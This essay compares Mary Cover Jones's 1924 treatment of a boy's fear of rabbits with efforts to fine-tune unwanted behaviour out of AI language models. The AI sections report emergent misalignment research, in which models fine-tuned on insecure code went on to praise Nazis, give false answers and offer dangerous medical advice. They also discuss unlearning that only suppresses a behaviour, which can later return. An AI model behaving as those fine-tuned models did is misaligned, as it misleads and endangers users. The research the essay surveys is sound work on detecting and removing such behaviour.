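# Removing a Learned Response: Mary Cover Jones's Treatment of Fear and the Retraining of AI Models

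## Background: conditioned fear, fine-tuning and what counts as removal

A learned response is a reaction that experience has attached to something that did not cause it before. People and animals acquire such responses all the time. AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, also do so in a looser sense, since their behaviour comes almost entirely from training on examples. Some learned responses are unwelcome. In 1924 the American psychologist Mary Cover Jones reported that she had rid a small boy, Peter, of his fear of rabbits. AI developers attempt something similar when they train a badly behaved model on better examples and hope the behaviour goes away without their having to rebuild the model. Comparing the two requires some terms from each field and a way to tell whether a response has gone or has merely stopped showing.

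### The fear nobody removed

Jones's work followed an experiment that John B. Watson and Rosalie Rayner of Johns Hopkins University published in 1920. Their subject, Albert B., was a placid infant who had lived in a hospital almost from birth. When he was about nine months old, they showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, some masks and cotton wool, and he feared none of them. Then one of the experimenters struck a steel bar with a hammer behind his head, and at the third blow he burst out crying.

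When Albert was eleven months old, they struck the bar just as he touched the rat, twice on the first day and, a week later, five more times. After the seventh pairing, they showed him the rat without striking the bar. He began to cry at once and crawled away so fast that they barely caught him at the edge of the table.

The noise was the unconditioned stimulus, an event that evokes the response without any learning. The rat had become a conditioned stimulus, or cue, which evokes the response because it was once paired with the unconditioned stimulus.

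Five days later the fear had spread to the rabbit, the dog, a sealskin coat and a Santa Claus mask, and more mildly to cotton wool, though Albert still played happily with his blocks. A month after the last pairing, the reactions were weaker but still there. The evidence is limited because the study had one subject and the experimenters "freshened" the fear with extra pairings during it, some of them with the rabbit and the dog. Only the first round of tests is therefore clean evidence of spread. In the final session, Albert even reached out and handled the rabbit's ear.

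Albert left the hospital that same day, and Watson and Rayner never tried to undo the conditioning, but they did list the methods they would have tried. One was to keep showing him the animals without the bad outcome until the response faded, which psychologists call extinction. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) points out that exposure therapy for anxiety disorders follows much the same procedure. Another was to feed Albert candy just as the animal appeared. This is counter-conditioning, which pairs the cue with something that evokes an opposite response. They also considered imitation.

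### How a language model learns

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. No single weight holds a fact or a habit. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to make models forget, stresses that knowledge is spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so changing one item can disturb related ones.

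Training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually came next. The loss for that token is −ln *p*, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives under its usual name, negative log-likelihood. A probability of 0.2 yields a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of about 0.1. The training program then works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

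θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The probabilities must add up to one, so making one continuation more likely lowers the total probability of the rest. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step taken for one prompt can change its answers to others.

Training from scratch starts from random weights and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic but starts from a trained model and continues on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned a range of models on 5,400 examples of computer code, which took 43 steps at 128 examples per step. They used low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added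 ones. Commercial models usually go through several rounds of fine-tuning, for instance to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests.

### An unwanted response learned from code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. A follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment. The training examples were requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the answer gave no warning. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave bad answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice.

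Two control sets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley's team suggested that training on answers that make sense without malicious intent does not make the model more malicious elsewhere.

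People usually quote a rate of 20% for the bad answers, but as Schreiber and Goldstein note, that figure rests on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The effect has been replicated in large models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the fine-tuning in four model families and had GPT-4o grade the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned behaviour.

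| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect is less consistent in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve openly available models, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. That fits the table, where both Qwen models are above that size. The table's middle column shows that Qwen3 lost eleven points after fine-tuning on harmless code, so anyone who compared only the scores before and after training on insecure code would blame the insecure examples for damage that fine-tuning did on its own.

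As with Albert, a narrow lesson led to a response that appeared well outside it, though in the model the cue is a kind of prompt. Albert already cried at the noise before anyone taught him anything, whereas the model had no existing reaction for the training to use, and the examples spelled out the response token by token. The response also spread more strangely in the model, which gave new *kinds* of bad answer to new kinds of question, while Albert's fear stayed the same as it spread to new objects.

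### Silent or gone

If a developer fine-tunes the misaligned model on good answers and the bad ones stop, the training may have suppressed or erased them. Suppression stops a response from appearing, while erasure also removes what produced it in the model or brain. Shankar and colleagues add a middle grade, in which the internal trace is weaker but still there, and they place most of the gradient-based methods they survey at the suppression end.

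In a toy example of this distinction, *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes small networks trained to compress sixteen features into four internal numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers next trained the networks to stop outputting one feature. The output for that feature fell to almost nothing, and its score as a detector was 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they restored only the bias, a constant added just before the output, to its old value, the score rose to 0.815. The recovery was partial, since the restored detector caught only about a third of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it shows that the signal was still present below the output's threshold.

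In those runs the researchers had frozen the part of the network that forms the internal representation, so it could hardly have lost the feature. When they let that part train at full speed too, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), and the score of a simple statistical probe of the internal numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes still detected a trace of the feature. A model whose output no longer shows a feature may therefore retain almost all of it or very little, depending partly on which weights the training could change.

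Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Fears come back after extinction, and the ways they return led researchers to think that extinction leaves the fear memory in place and adds a competing memory that inhibits it, a view Carpenter and colleagues summarise. Four forms of return serve as tests of whether a fear has been removed.

- Renewal is the return of a treated response in a setting other than the one in which it was treated, as when a patient who has learned to speak calmly in the therapist's office panics at work.
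- Spontaneous recovery is its return after time has passed.
- Reinstatement is its return after a reminder of the original bad event, for instance when classmates laugh at a student who had got over a fear of public speaking.
- Savings are the amount by which relearning a lost response is faster than learning it the first time.

Three of the four carry over to models fairly easily. Researchers can test for renewal by changing the format or subject of the prompt, and for reinstatement by showing the model a few of the old bad examples. They can measure savings by comparing how many steps the model needs to learn a behaviour before and after treatment. If it first needed 40 steps and needs 10 to relearn it, the saving is 75%. Researchers have run relearning tests of this kind on real models. Spontaneous recovery is harder to translate because a stored model's weights do not change over time.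 The closest equivalent is probably further training on unrelated material.

These tests can show that some of a learned response remains, but they can't show that all of it is gone, because a setting or reminder that nobody has tried might still bring it back.

### The model that never saw the examples

Machine learning researchers usually judge full removal by comparison with a model that never trained on the unwanted examples. To get this model, they delete those examples from the training set and train again from scratch in the same way. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* calls the result the retrained model and defines exact unlearning by reference to it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) take the squared difference between the predictions of the model after unlearning and those of the retrained model, averaged over a set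 of test inputs. Removal succeeds if this average falls below a chosen tolerance.

By this yardstick, a treated model can show too little of the unwanted behaviour. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which objects to loose use of the word "unlearning", notes that a model retrained without certain data may still answer some questions about it correctly, from other sources or by inference. A model that refuses all such questions seems to have forgotten more, but its behaviour is further from that of the retrained model, which is the reference. Similarly, a model never trained on Betley's examples of insecure code will still write a security flaw now and then, so a treated model that never writes one has learned something new.

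The order of training complicates this, though. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that if two copies learn the same datasets in opposite orders and then undergo the same procedure for unlearning one set of examples, their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps. Past a certain point, at least one of them must miss the target. In language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, they saw the same divergence within a few steps, and the models generally forgot material most slowly when they had learned it last. The proof covers gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on only the unwanted examples. It does not rule out methods that also train on wanted responses, which are closest to what Jones did. Still, it is a reason to specify the yardstick fully, as a model with the same starting point and the same other training in the same order, with only the unwanted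 examples missing.

Cost is the main reason not to simply make the retrained model, even if it is the ideal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The smaller figure is the relevant one, because retraining would not repeat all the experiments behind a model, and it covers several models. Even one model's share is a lot to spend on removing one bad habit, and the developer would have to spend it again when another was discovered. The developer would also have to find the offending examples among trillions of tokens.

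This comparison is much easier for emergent misalignment in the laboratory. The bad examples came in one short round of fine-tuning at the end, so the copy saved beforehand was not trained on them. The copy fine-tuned on secure code is a better comparison for some purposes, since it had the same amount of training on the same requests. Researchers can therefore treat the misaligned model and measure how much it still differs from one that never needed treatment.

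## What Mary Cover Jones did and what she found

Mary Cover Jones worked with a changing population of small children, using a laboratory diary and with John B. Watson as an adviser. She could not compare Peter with an identical child who had not been treated. In 1924 she published two papers on the work. *A Laboratory Study of Fear* (Jones, 1924) told Peter's story. *The Elimination of Children's Fears* compared seven ways of treating fear, with Peter as one case among several.

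### The children

The 70 children, aged from three months to seven years, lived in an institution that took them in for short periods, usually because someone at home was ill, the parents had separated or the mother went out to work. Families paid by the week, so the very poor were missing, and Jones judged the group to be normal. She could live in the building and take a child to the laboratory every day, but she could not control when the children arrived, left, ate or slept.

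To find fears worth treating, she exposed the children to a fairly standard set of situations. She left them alone, in a dark room, or with other children who were afraid. She showed them masks, made loud noises and suddenly produced a snake, a white rat, a rabbit or a frog. Most of the children showed no fear that she could see. In the 2024 centenary article *Happy 100th anniversary, behavior therapy!*, Alpers credits her with the first systematic comparison of behavioural treatments, in a group of at least 70. She must have treated far fewer children than that, but she did not report the number.

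### Seven methods

Many people at the time believed that children would lose a fear if adults kept them away from the thing they feared. Jones called this elimination through disuse, and her cases went against it. Rose, aged 21 months, burst into tears at a rabbit, and seventeen days later she cried and trembled at it again. Eleanor, the same age, touched a frog, which jumped. After two months without animals, she ran from the pen crying when the frog hopped.

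Bobby, aged 30 months, is the most interesting of these cases because he had already had some treatment. He had been mildly afraid of a rat, but after three days of training he would share a pen with it and touch it. He then went nearly two months without seeing a rat. When Jones came in holding one, he ran out of the pen and cried. Jones classified the case under disuse, but it looks more like spontaneous recovery, though the example is imperfect because the rat was now in her hand rather than loose in the pen.

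Verbal appeal, or trying to talk the child out of the fear, did no better. Most of the children were too young for it, so the evidence comes from one four-year-old, Jean, who was very frightened of the rabbit. Jones talked with her about rabbits for ten minutes a day, using stories, toys, modelling clay and a *Peter Rabbit* picture book. Jean began to talk readily about rabbits and even pretended she had stroked the laboratory's rabbit. After a week Jones brought in the real animal. Jean backed away, touched it reluctantly while Jones held it, and ran about sobbing once it was on the floor. After three more days of talk, Jean left the institution, still as afraid as ever as far as Jones could tell.

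Jones used the term "negative adaptation" for showing the child the feared thing repeatedly, with no other help, until the child got used to it. This is close to extinction. Godfried, aged three, at first cried and retreated from a white rat. At the next showing he approached it cautiously and jumped back whenever it moved. A few days later he smiled and asked Jones to put it on the floor, and three hours after that he stayed where he was when the rat ran up and touched him.

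Jones counted this as a success but did not trust negative adaptation. In her experience, repetition alone was more likely to make a fear build up than to reduce it. She thought Godfried had perhaps improved because he expected a bite and never got one, which is roughly how extinction should work. For most of these fears, she also wanted the child to accept the animal or even like it, not just become indifferent to it. Alpers points out that negative adaptation resembles exposure training, which later became the most widely used treatment in the field. Her low opinion of the method now looks wrong, at least as a judgment on exposure as therapists practise it today.

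Repression meant trying to shame or scold a child out of a fear. Jones refused to use this method, but she saw the children use it on each other. Arthur, aged four, had cried and run away from an aquarium of frogs when no other children were there. In front of four other boys, he swaggered up to it, then screamed and ran when one of them turned to him with a frog in his hand. The boys chased him and laughed at him, but this did not reduce his fear. This is a clear case of suppression, since Arthur held back his response only until the frog came close.

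Distraction eased the children's fear for a while. Jones put crayons that Arthur wanted next to a frog. He darted in, grabbed them and darted out, then announced that the frog had not bitten him and that he would take it home in a little box. Another boy, Sidney, whined when the rabbit came near but stopped if an adult got him talking about its name. Jones suspected that a distracted child simply forgot the animal for the moment. If so, the fear might be just as strong afterwards.

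She had more faith in what she called direct conditioning, now known as counter-conditioning. She sat a hungry child in a high chair with something to eat and brought in the feared animal. When the child reacted, she moved the animal away until the child could go on eating. As the child ate, she slowly brought it closer, put it on the table and finally let it come within reach. The distance at which the child would still eat was a rough measure of how strong the fear was relative to the hunger. The method worked better the hungrier the child was, up to a point. Since she could not change the mealtimes, she used the mid-morning lunch.

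The child reacts well to the food and badly to the animal, and Jones warned that a careless experimenter who pairs the two could make the child afraid of the food. The treatment therefore depends on keeping the animal far enough away that the child goes on eating.

In social imitation, Jones's name for peer modelling, the child watches others respond without fear. Bobby, the boy who had feared the rat, also cried at a rabbit in a basket. Two girls in his pen ran up to look at it and chattered about it, and he wanted to see it too. Vincent, aged 21 months, learned his fear from another child. He had laughed and reached for the rabbit until he shared a pen with Rosey, probably the Rose of the disuse case, who cried at it. He then feared it for more than two weeks, until a boy named Eli led him over and got him to touch it, and he laughed again.

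Jones concluded that only direct conditioning and social imitation had unqualified success. The other five methods sometimes helped, but she would not rely on them alone. Her conclusion is hard to assess because she did not report how many children received each method or how many of them improved. Bobby and Vincent each changed within minutes, and she gave no later test of either boy with the rabbit. She also admitted that she had rarely used any of the methods in pure form, because she aimed to cure the child with whatever suited the moment.

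### Peter's fears

Jones began to study Peter in early December, when he was two years and ten months old. He was active and popular, had an IQ of 102, and was very possessive about toys. Unlike Albert, he had learned his fears outside the laboratory, but Jones thought he could almost have been Albert a little older.

In the first test, Peter was playing in a crib when the experimenter, hidden behind a screen, let a white rat in behind him. He screamed and fell flat on his back. Jones took him out and put in a girl named Barbara, who calmly picked up the rat. Peter watched from a chair and complained about "my beads" whenever the rat touched a string of beads he had left there, but he refused to get down. It took him 25 minutes to start playing freely again.

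The next day he cried at a fur rug, a fur coat and a hat with feathers, and he whimpered and drew back from cotton wool. A white ball, a wooden doll, a woolly sweater and a toy rabbit made of rough cloth did not trouble him. Evidently fur could frighten him even when it wasn't on a rabbit, but a rabbit's shape alone was not enough.

He reacted even more strongly to a live rabbit than to the rat, so Jones chose to treat his fear of the rabbit. This would let her find out whether removing one of a child's several related fears also removes the others, a question Watson had hoped to settle with Albert.

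### Seven sessions and a dog

At first, Jones had Peter play in the laboratory every day with three other children, whom she chose because they were not afraid of the rabbit and were generally well adjusted. The rabbit was there for part of the time, and she occasionally brought Peter in alone to check his progress. She did not record using food at this stage.

Peter went from terror to calm within seven sessions. In the seventh, one of the children remarked that Peter did not cry when the rabbit came out. Peter agreed, though he was a little worried that the rabbit might eat his kiddie car. Two girls stroked the rabbit, and then Peter touched it on the back and boasted about doing so.

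Then Peter caught scarlet fever. Jones wrote that he was away for two months, although the dates she gave, 17 December to 7 March, span more than eleven weeks. As he and a nurse were getting into a taxi outside the hospital, a large dog ran past and jumped at them. It terrified them both, and Peter lay pale and silent in the taxi. When he came back to the laboratory, his fear of the rabbit had returned to its early level.

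Jones blamed the dog for the relapse, and she may have been right, since Peter was ill, in a strange place and with an adult who was frightened too. But she reported no test between the illness and the dog, so the fear could already have returned by itself. Bobby's fear of the rat came back after a shorter gap with no such incident. The dog may also have given Peter a new fear that spread to the rabbit, as Albert's fear had spread from a rat to a dog. In that case, the relapse is no evidence that the old fear had survived the play sessions. Jones's record doesn't show which explanation is correct, so we can't tell from it whether the play had suppressed the fear or erased it.

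### Food and company

After the relapse, Jones turned to direct conditioning. On 10 March, Peter sat in his high chair eating candy while she put the rabbit, in a wire cage, on a table four feet away. He cried until it was 20 feet away. He then went back to his candy but kept fussing, and after three minutes he burst into tears again, so she removed the rabbit. From then on, she brought the cage as close as she could without interfering with his eating. The sessions took place once or twice a day for about seven weeks.

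She plotted his progress on a scale of seventeen "degrees of toleration", which she had drawn from her notes:

1. Fears the caged rabbit anywhere in the room
2. Tolerates the cage at 12 feet
3. Tolerates it at 4 feet
4. Tolerates it at 3 feet
5. Tolerates it close by
6. Tolerates the rabbit loose in the room
7. Touches it while the experimenter holds it
8. Touches it when it is loose
9. Defies it by spitting, throwing things or imitating it
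10. Accepts it on the tray of his high chair
11. Squats beside it, undefended
12. Helps to carry it to its cage
13. Holds it on his lap
14. Stays in the room alone with it
15. Accepts it in his play pen
16. Fondles it
17. Lets it nibble his fingers

Her chart shows plateaus and sudden gains. Jones picked out four sharp rises after Peter's return from hospital, all on days when a third person was in the room. On the first of these days, Peter and a boy named Lawrence were eating candy when she set the cage down 12 feet away. Peter began to cry. Lawrence climbed down and ran over to look at the rabbit, and Peter followed him. The next two rises came when a student assistant, Dr. S., was present. Peter adored him and insisted that he was his "papa". Dr. S. did not openly encourage him with the rabbit, and Jones guessed that his presence made Peter feel better in general. The fourth rise came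 in the 21st session. Peter did not want the rabbit near him, so Jones gave it to another child to hold. Peter then wanted it on his own lap and held it for an instant.

Peter had one sharp setback in this period, when the rabbit scratched him slightly as he helped carry it to its cage, but he soon recovered. The scratch was a real injury from the animal he had feared, yet it set him back much less than a dog that had only jumped at him. The two events are hardly comparable in violence, and Peter was ill when the dog jumped at him, but the difference at least fits the idea that the later training had gone deeper. In one of the last sessions he also stayed calm while another child was visibly upset by the rabbit, whereas Vincent, in a similar position, had immediately become afraid too.

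On 29 April Peter stood in his high chair, looking out of the window, and asked where the rabbit was. When it arrived he patted it but found it too heavy to lift. The experimenter helped him put it on the window sill, at his request, and he played with it there for several minutes. Jones's notes for that session mention no food, so it seems that by then he could enjoy the rabbit without eating.

He said very little that showed this, apart from occasionally saying towards the end that he liked the rabbit. Jean had learned to talk happily about rabbits but was still afraid of them, so for these two children at least, what they said was a poor guide to how afraid they were.

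### The story that food cured him

Later accounts tend to mention the food but leave out the other people involved. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *15.4 Behavior Therapy*, Peter has milk and crackers while the rabbit comes a little closer every day for almost two months. The chapter omits the other children, the illness, the dog and the relapse. The only food that Jones's own notes name for Peter is candy. A teaching text from Lumen Learning says she replaced fear with relaxation, which appears in neither of her papers and was part of the therapy that Joseph Wolpe developed in the 1950s. Specialists also shorten the story. *Exposure Therapy* (Telch, Cobb and Lancaster, 2014) mentions only the gradual presentation of the rabbit together with Peter's favourite food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) likens her procedures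 to extinction, which fits poorly with her distrust of repetition on its own.

Jones is partly responsible for this. In the paper on the seven methods, she used Peter as her example of direct conditioning, printed only the notes for 10 March and 29 April, and attributed his improvement specifically to the training. That paper omits the December play sessions, Lawrence and Dr. S. In the full case history, Jones wrote that other children occasionally came in to help during the feeding sessions, and she attributed two of the four sharp rises to their influence.

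Food may still have caused much of Peter's improvement, since it was the regular part of the treatment from March onwards, but Jones never tried it on him by itself. The competing response, the small steps and the example of others acted on him together, sometimes within the same few minutes, so we can't tell from his case which of them were necessary. Anyone who hopes to apply the treatment to another kind of learner would need other experiments to find out.

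### The fears she did not treat

Jones had trained Peter only on the rabbit. At a last interview, after he had gone home, she showed him the other things from her early tests again, along with two kinds of animal that do not appear in those tests.

| Object | First tests | Last interview |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton wool | Whimpered, drew back, cried | No fear |
| Fur coat | Cried | No fear |
| Feathers | Cried at a feathered hat | No fear |
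| Fur rug | Cried | Picked it up and carried it when asked |
| Rat | Screamed and fell over | Carried a tin box of rats or frogs about |
| Mouse | Not tested | Slight distress, then watched it with interest |
| Worms | Not tested | Slight distress, then carried them about |

The improvement did spread, but unevenly. Peter had completely lost his fear of cotton, the coat and feathers. With the rats and the rug, which had a stuffed head, Jones reported great improvement but none of the fondness he showed for the rabbit. Macmillan's chapter overstates this result by saying he lost his fear of the rat entirely. If the improvement had depended only on resemblance to the rabbit, his fear of the rat should have decreased more than his fear of feathers. Perhaps it decreased less because he had been so much more afraid of the rat to begin with.

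The mouse and the worms are weaker evidence. Jones took Peter's quick recovery as a sign that he now coped better with strange animals in general. That is plausible, but there was no earlier test to show how he would have reacted to them in December. Peter also met all these things with an experimenter he knew well, so the interview did not test how he would react to them among strangers.

### How far to trust the result

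Jones chose to publish Peter's case partly because his progress was marked, so the case shows what is possible but is a poor guide to the usual result. She did not treat a similar child by other means for comparison, and Peter was nearly five months older by the end. Simply Psychology's *Little Peter, Cover-Jones (1924)*, a teaching page, objects that the gaps between sessions varied and that he might have improved with time anyway. Rose, Eleanor and Bobby are some evidence against improvement with time alone, since their fears did not fade when Jones left them untreated for weeks. But there were only three of them, she selected them to make a point, and none went untreated for as long as Peter's case lasted.

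Her scale also has problems. She wrote the seventeen steps afterward, from notes on the same boy whose progress they were supposed to measure. To check that the steps formed a real progression, she gave them in random order to six graduate students and instructors in psychology, who ranked them by how much tolerance each showed. Their rankings had an average correlation of .70 with hers, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is reasonable agreement, but it leaves doubt about particular steps, such as whether spitting at a rabbit shows more tolerance than touching it.

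The judges could not correct for Jones deciding what to offer Peter and when. He could not let the rabbit nibble his fingers while it was in a cage across the room, so some of the rise on the chart reflects her schedule. The steps are also unequal in size, and the sessions were unevenly spaced, as she pointed out. The height of any one jump on the chart therefore means little. These problems don't cast much doubt on the overall change, since a boy who cried at a caged rabbit four feet away was playing with it on a window sill seven weeks later. Apart from one pair of blood-pressure readings, all her evidence came from observing what Peter did and said.

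Jones left two questions open. One was where the fear had come from. Peter had probably never met a white rat, so his fear of rats had presumably spread from a fear of something else, and Jones believed the same was true of every fear she had removed. She did not know whether treating these secondary fears would also remove the original one, and she could not test this without knowing what the original was. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they train a bad behaviour out of a model using the prompts where they happened to notice it, without knowing which training examples taught it.

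Jones thought Peter's outlook was discouraging. He had gone back to a single furnished room that he shared with his parents and a resentful older brother. His mother tried to control him by frightening him, for example by telling him that someone wanted to steal him. Jones was still in touch with the family when she wrote, but the paper does not report how Peter was doing months or years later.

*Introduction to "A Laboratory Study of Fear"* (Rutherford, 2001) relates that the study was too small to count as a doctoral dissertation, so Jones wrote hers on the early behaviour of 365 infants. Her work on fear got little attention until the 1960s, when behaviour therapy was taking shape as a field. By then she had spent much of her career following some 200 schoolchildren into middle age. In 1974 she told a conference that she would now be less satisfied to treat a three-year-old's fears without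 following up later.

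## Replacing the response: counter-conditioning and contrastive fine-tuning

While Peter ate candy with the rabbit in view, he could learn that the rabbit was harmless and also enjoy the candy. Counter-conditioning adds the candy to extinction, which uses only the harmless rabbit. Jones's cases could not show how much the candy mattered. Later experimenters have compared the two methods in rats, students and schoolchildren, and most also checked whether the fear came back.

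### Wolpe's cats and other reasons to expect an advantage

Joseph Wolpe, a South African psychiatrist, gave the best-known argument for adding something pleasant. In the late 1940s he shocked cats in a cage until they refused to eat there even when hungry. He then offered them food in a room that looked little like the laboratory. Once they ate calmly there, he fed them in a room that looked more like the laboratory, and so on until they ate in the cage.

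Wolpe explained this by reciprocal inhibition, a term from physiology for the way one muscle relaxes as the opposing muscle contracts. He thought eating and fear inhibit each other in a similar way. If the fear is weak enough for the cat to eat, eating suppresses the fear, and each time this happens the link between the cue and the fear weakens. If the fear is too strong, the cat doesn't eat and the link doesn't weaken. Jones had kept the rabbit at a distance for much the same reason.

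With adult patients, Wolpe mostly used muscle relaxation instead of food. In systematic desensitisation, the patient learns to relax, lists feared situations from the mildest to the worst, and imagines the mildest while relaxed. When that scene no longer causes distress, the patient moves to the next. Keller and colleagues (2021) trace the therapy back to Jones's work. Patients improved, but later trials that left out the relaxation generally found about as much improvement, so the therapy's success is weak evidence for reciprocal inhibition.

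Learning theory offers a different argument. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning from 1972, each trial changes what the animal expects by

ΔV = k × (λ − V)

Here V is the outcome the animal expects after the cue, λ is the outcome that follows, and k is a learning rate. If a shock counts as −1, nothing as 0 and sugar as +1, a rat that fully expects a shock starts at −1. With k at 0.2, its expectation rises to −0.51 after three trials with nothing and to −0.02 after three trials with sugar, which works faster because it differs more from what the rat expects.

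However, a faster treatment may not last longer, and this model can't predict whether it will. Rajagopal and Polk point out in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (2024) that the model treats extinction as simple unlearning that holds in every setting. It therefore can't explain why an extinguished fear returns in a different room.

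### Whether the fear comes back

The clearest result in favour of counter-conditioning comes from rats. Correia, McGrath and colleagues (2016), in *Amygdala-ventral striatum circuit activation decreases long-term fear*, taught rats to fear a tone by following it with a shock to the feet. Eighteen rats then had four daily sessions of extinction. Another sixteen had two sessions of extinction, then two in which they also got sugar water after the tone. The extinction had to come first because a frightened rat freezes instead of exploring and never finds the sugar. On day 55, the rats that had received sugar with the feared tone froze less when they heard it and had less of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood. Sugar after a different tone had no clear benefit, which suggests that the sugar had to be paired with the feared tone, though only three rats had that treatment.

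Holmes, Leung and Westbrook published the opposite result in the same year, in *Counterconditioned fear responses exhibit greater renewal than extinguished fear responses*. They tested whether fear returned after a change of place rather than after a delay. Their rats learned to fear a cue in one chamber and were treated in another, where either sugar or nothing followed the cue. When the rats were returned to the first chamber, those that had received sugar froze more than the others.

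To check whether this happened only because the rats had received shocks in the first chamber, Holmes and colleagues gave each rat four feared cues and two treatment chambers with matching histories. In each chamber, they followed one cue with sugar and extinguished another by presenting it alone. The sugar cue caused less freezing than the extinguished cue when they tested both in the chamber where they had treated them, but more in the other treatment chamber. They had considered beforehand that sugar might help an animal distinguish the cue's two meanings, sugar in the treatment chamber and shock elsewhere, and so preserve the original meaning better than extinction does.

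Rajagopal and Polk's computer simulation of the brain's fear circuit predicts the reverse, that animals show less fear in new places after counter-conditioning than after extinction. The model assumes that the animal links the reward to the cue but links extinction to the place, so the prediction follows almost directly. Holmes's results in rats are evidence against this prediction. They don't contradict Correia's results, because moving to another chamber and waiting eight weeks are different tests.

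Results in people are also divided. *The effects of aversive-to-appetitive counterconditioning on implicit and explicit fear memory* (2020) describes an experiment in which adults received shocks with pictures of animals and tools. The experimenters then showed pictures from one category alone and pictures from the other with a positive outcome. A day later, skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was lower for the category paired with the positive outcome.

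Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, compared two groups of 24 people in a brain scanner. Both groups first learned that pictures from one category came with a shock half the time. The extinction group then saw more of these pictures without shocks, while the counterconditioning group could earn 50 cents per picture by responding quickly. The next day, the extinction group's pupils again widened more at the feared category than at the safe one, but the counterconditioning group's did not.

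This evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. It comes from 15 people in each group, because the other recordings were incomplete. The follow-up comparisons gave *p* values of 0.046 and 0.043, and only with one-tailed tests, which count differences in the predicted direction. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer noted that these are its weakest statistics. Skin conductance did not differ between the groups, and the reinstatement test was uninformative because the reminder shocks did not revive the fear in either group.

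The scans showed that the feared pictures activated the nucleus accumbens in the paid group, a region that responds when people expect a reward. A part of the prefrontal cortex that helps inhibit fear during extinction became less active. Counter-conditioning therefore seems to be a different process from extinction, not just a stronger form of it.

Two larger studies found no advantage. Disliking a cue is one predictor of later relapse, so van Dis, Hagenaars and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing negative stimulus valence does not attenuate the return of fear*, tried to make the cue more likeable. In experiments with 87 and 90 students, they showed pleasant film clips after a picture that had previously been paired with shocks. Students who saw the clips disliked the picture less than those who had ordinary extinction did, but their fear returned just as much, both spontaneously and after reminder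 shocks. Quintero, Morís and López (2024), in *Evaluating the effects of counterconditioning, novelty-facilitated, and standard extinction*, taught 257 students to expect an unpleasant sound after a coloured shape. They then followed the shape with a pleasant sound, a neutral sound or nothing. A day later, the pleasant sound had not measurably reduced the return of the expectation. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a large advantage is unlikely in this setting, but a small one is possible.

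Quintero and colleagues included the neutral sound because Dunsmoor, Campese and colleagues (2015) had found that replacing the shock with a neutral tone left both rats and people less fearful the next day than ordinary extinction did. If that is right, the new outcome may not have to be pleasant. It may be enough that something definite happens, since silence leaves the learner unsure whether the shock is still coming. Quintero and colleagues did not find this benefit, but it would be more useful to AI developers than one that depends on pleasure, because they can give a model a definite new answer but not an enjoyable one.

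The study closest to Jones's work used much milder fears than Peter's. Newall, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *The relative effectiveness of extinction and counter-conditioning in diminishing children's fear*, showed children aged seven to twelve two unfamiliar animals, one of them followed by a scared face. Some children then saw that animal followed by a happy face, some saw it alone, and some saw scrambled words instead. Among the 41 children who had clearly learned the fear, the happy face reduced the fear they reported compared with the scrambled words. The effect of seeing the animal alone fell just short of the study's threshold. This small difference is weak grounds for ranking the two treatments, especially as only 11 of these children saw the happy face and the difference disappeared in the full sample of 66. The test also came straight after the treatment, so it couldn't show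 whether either effect lasted.

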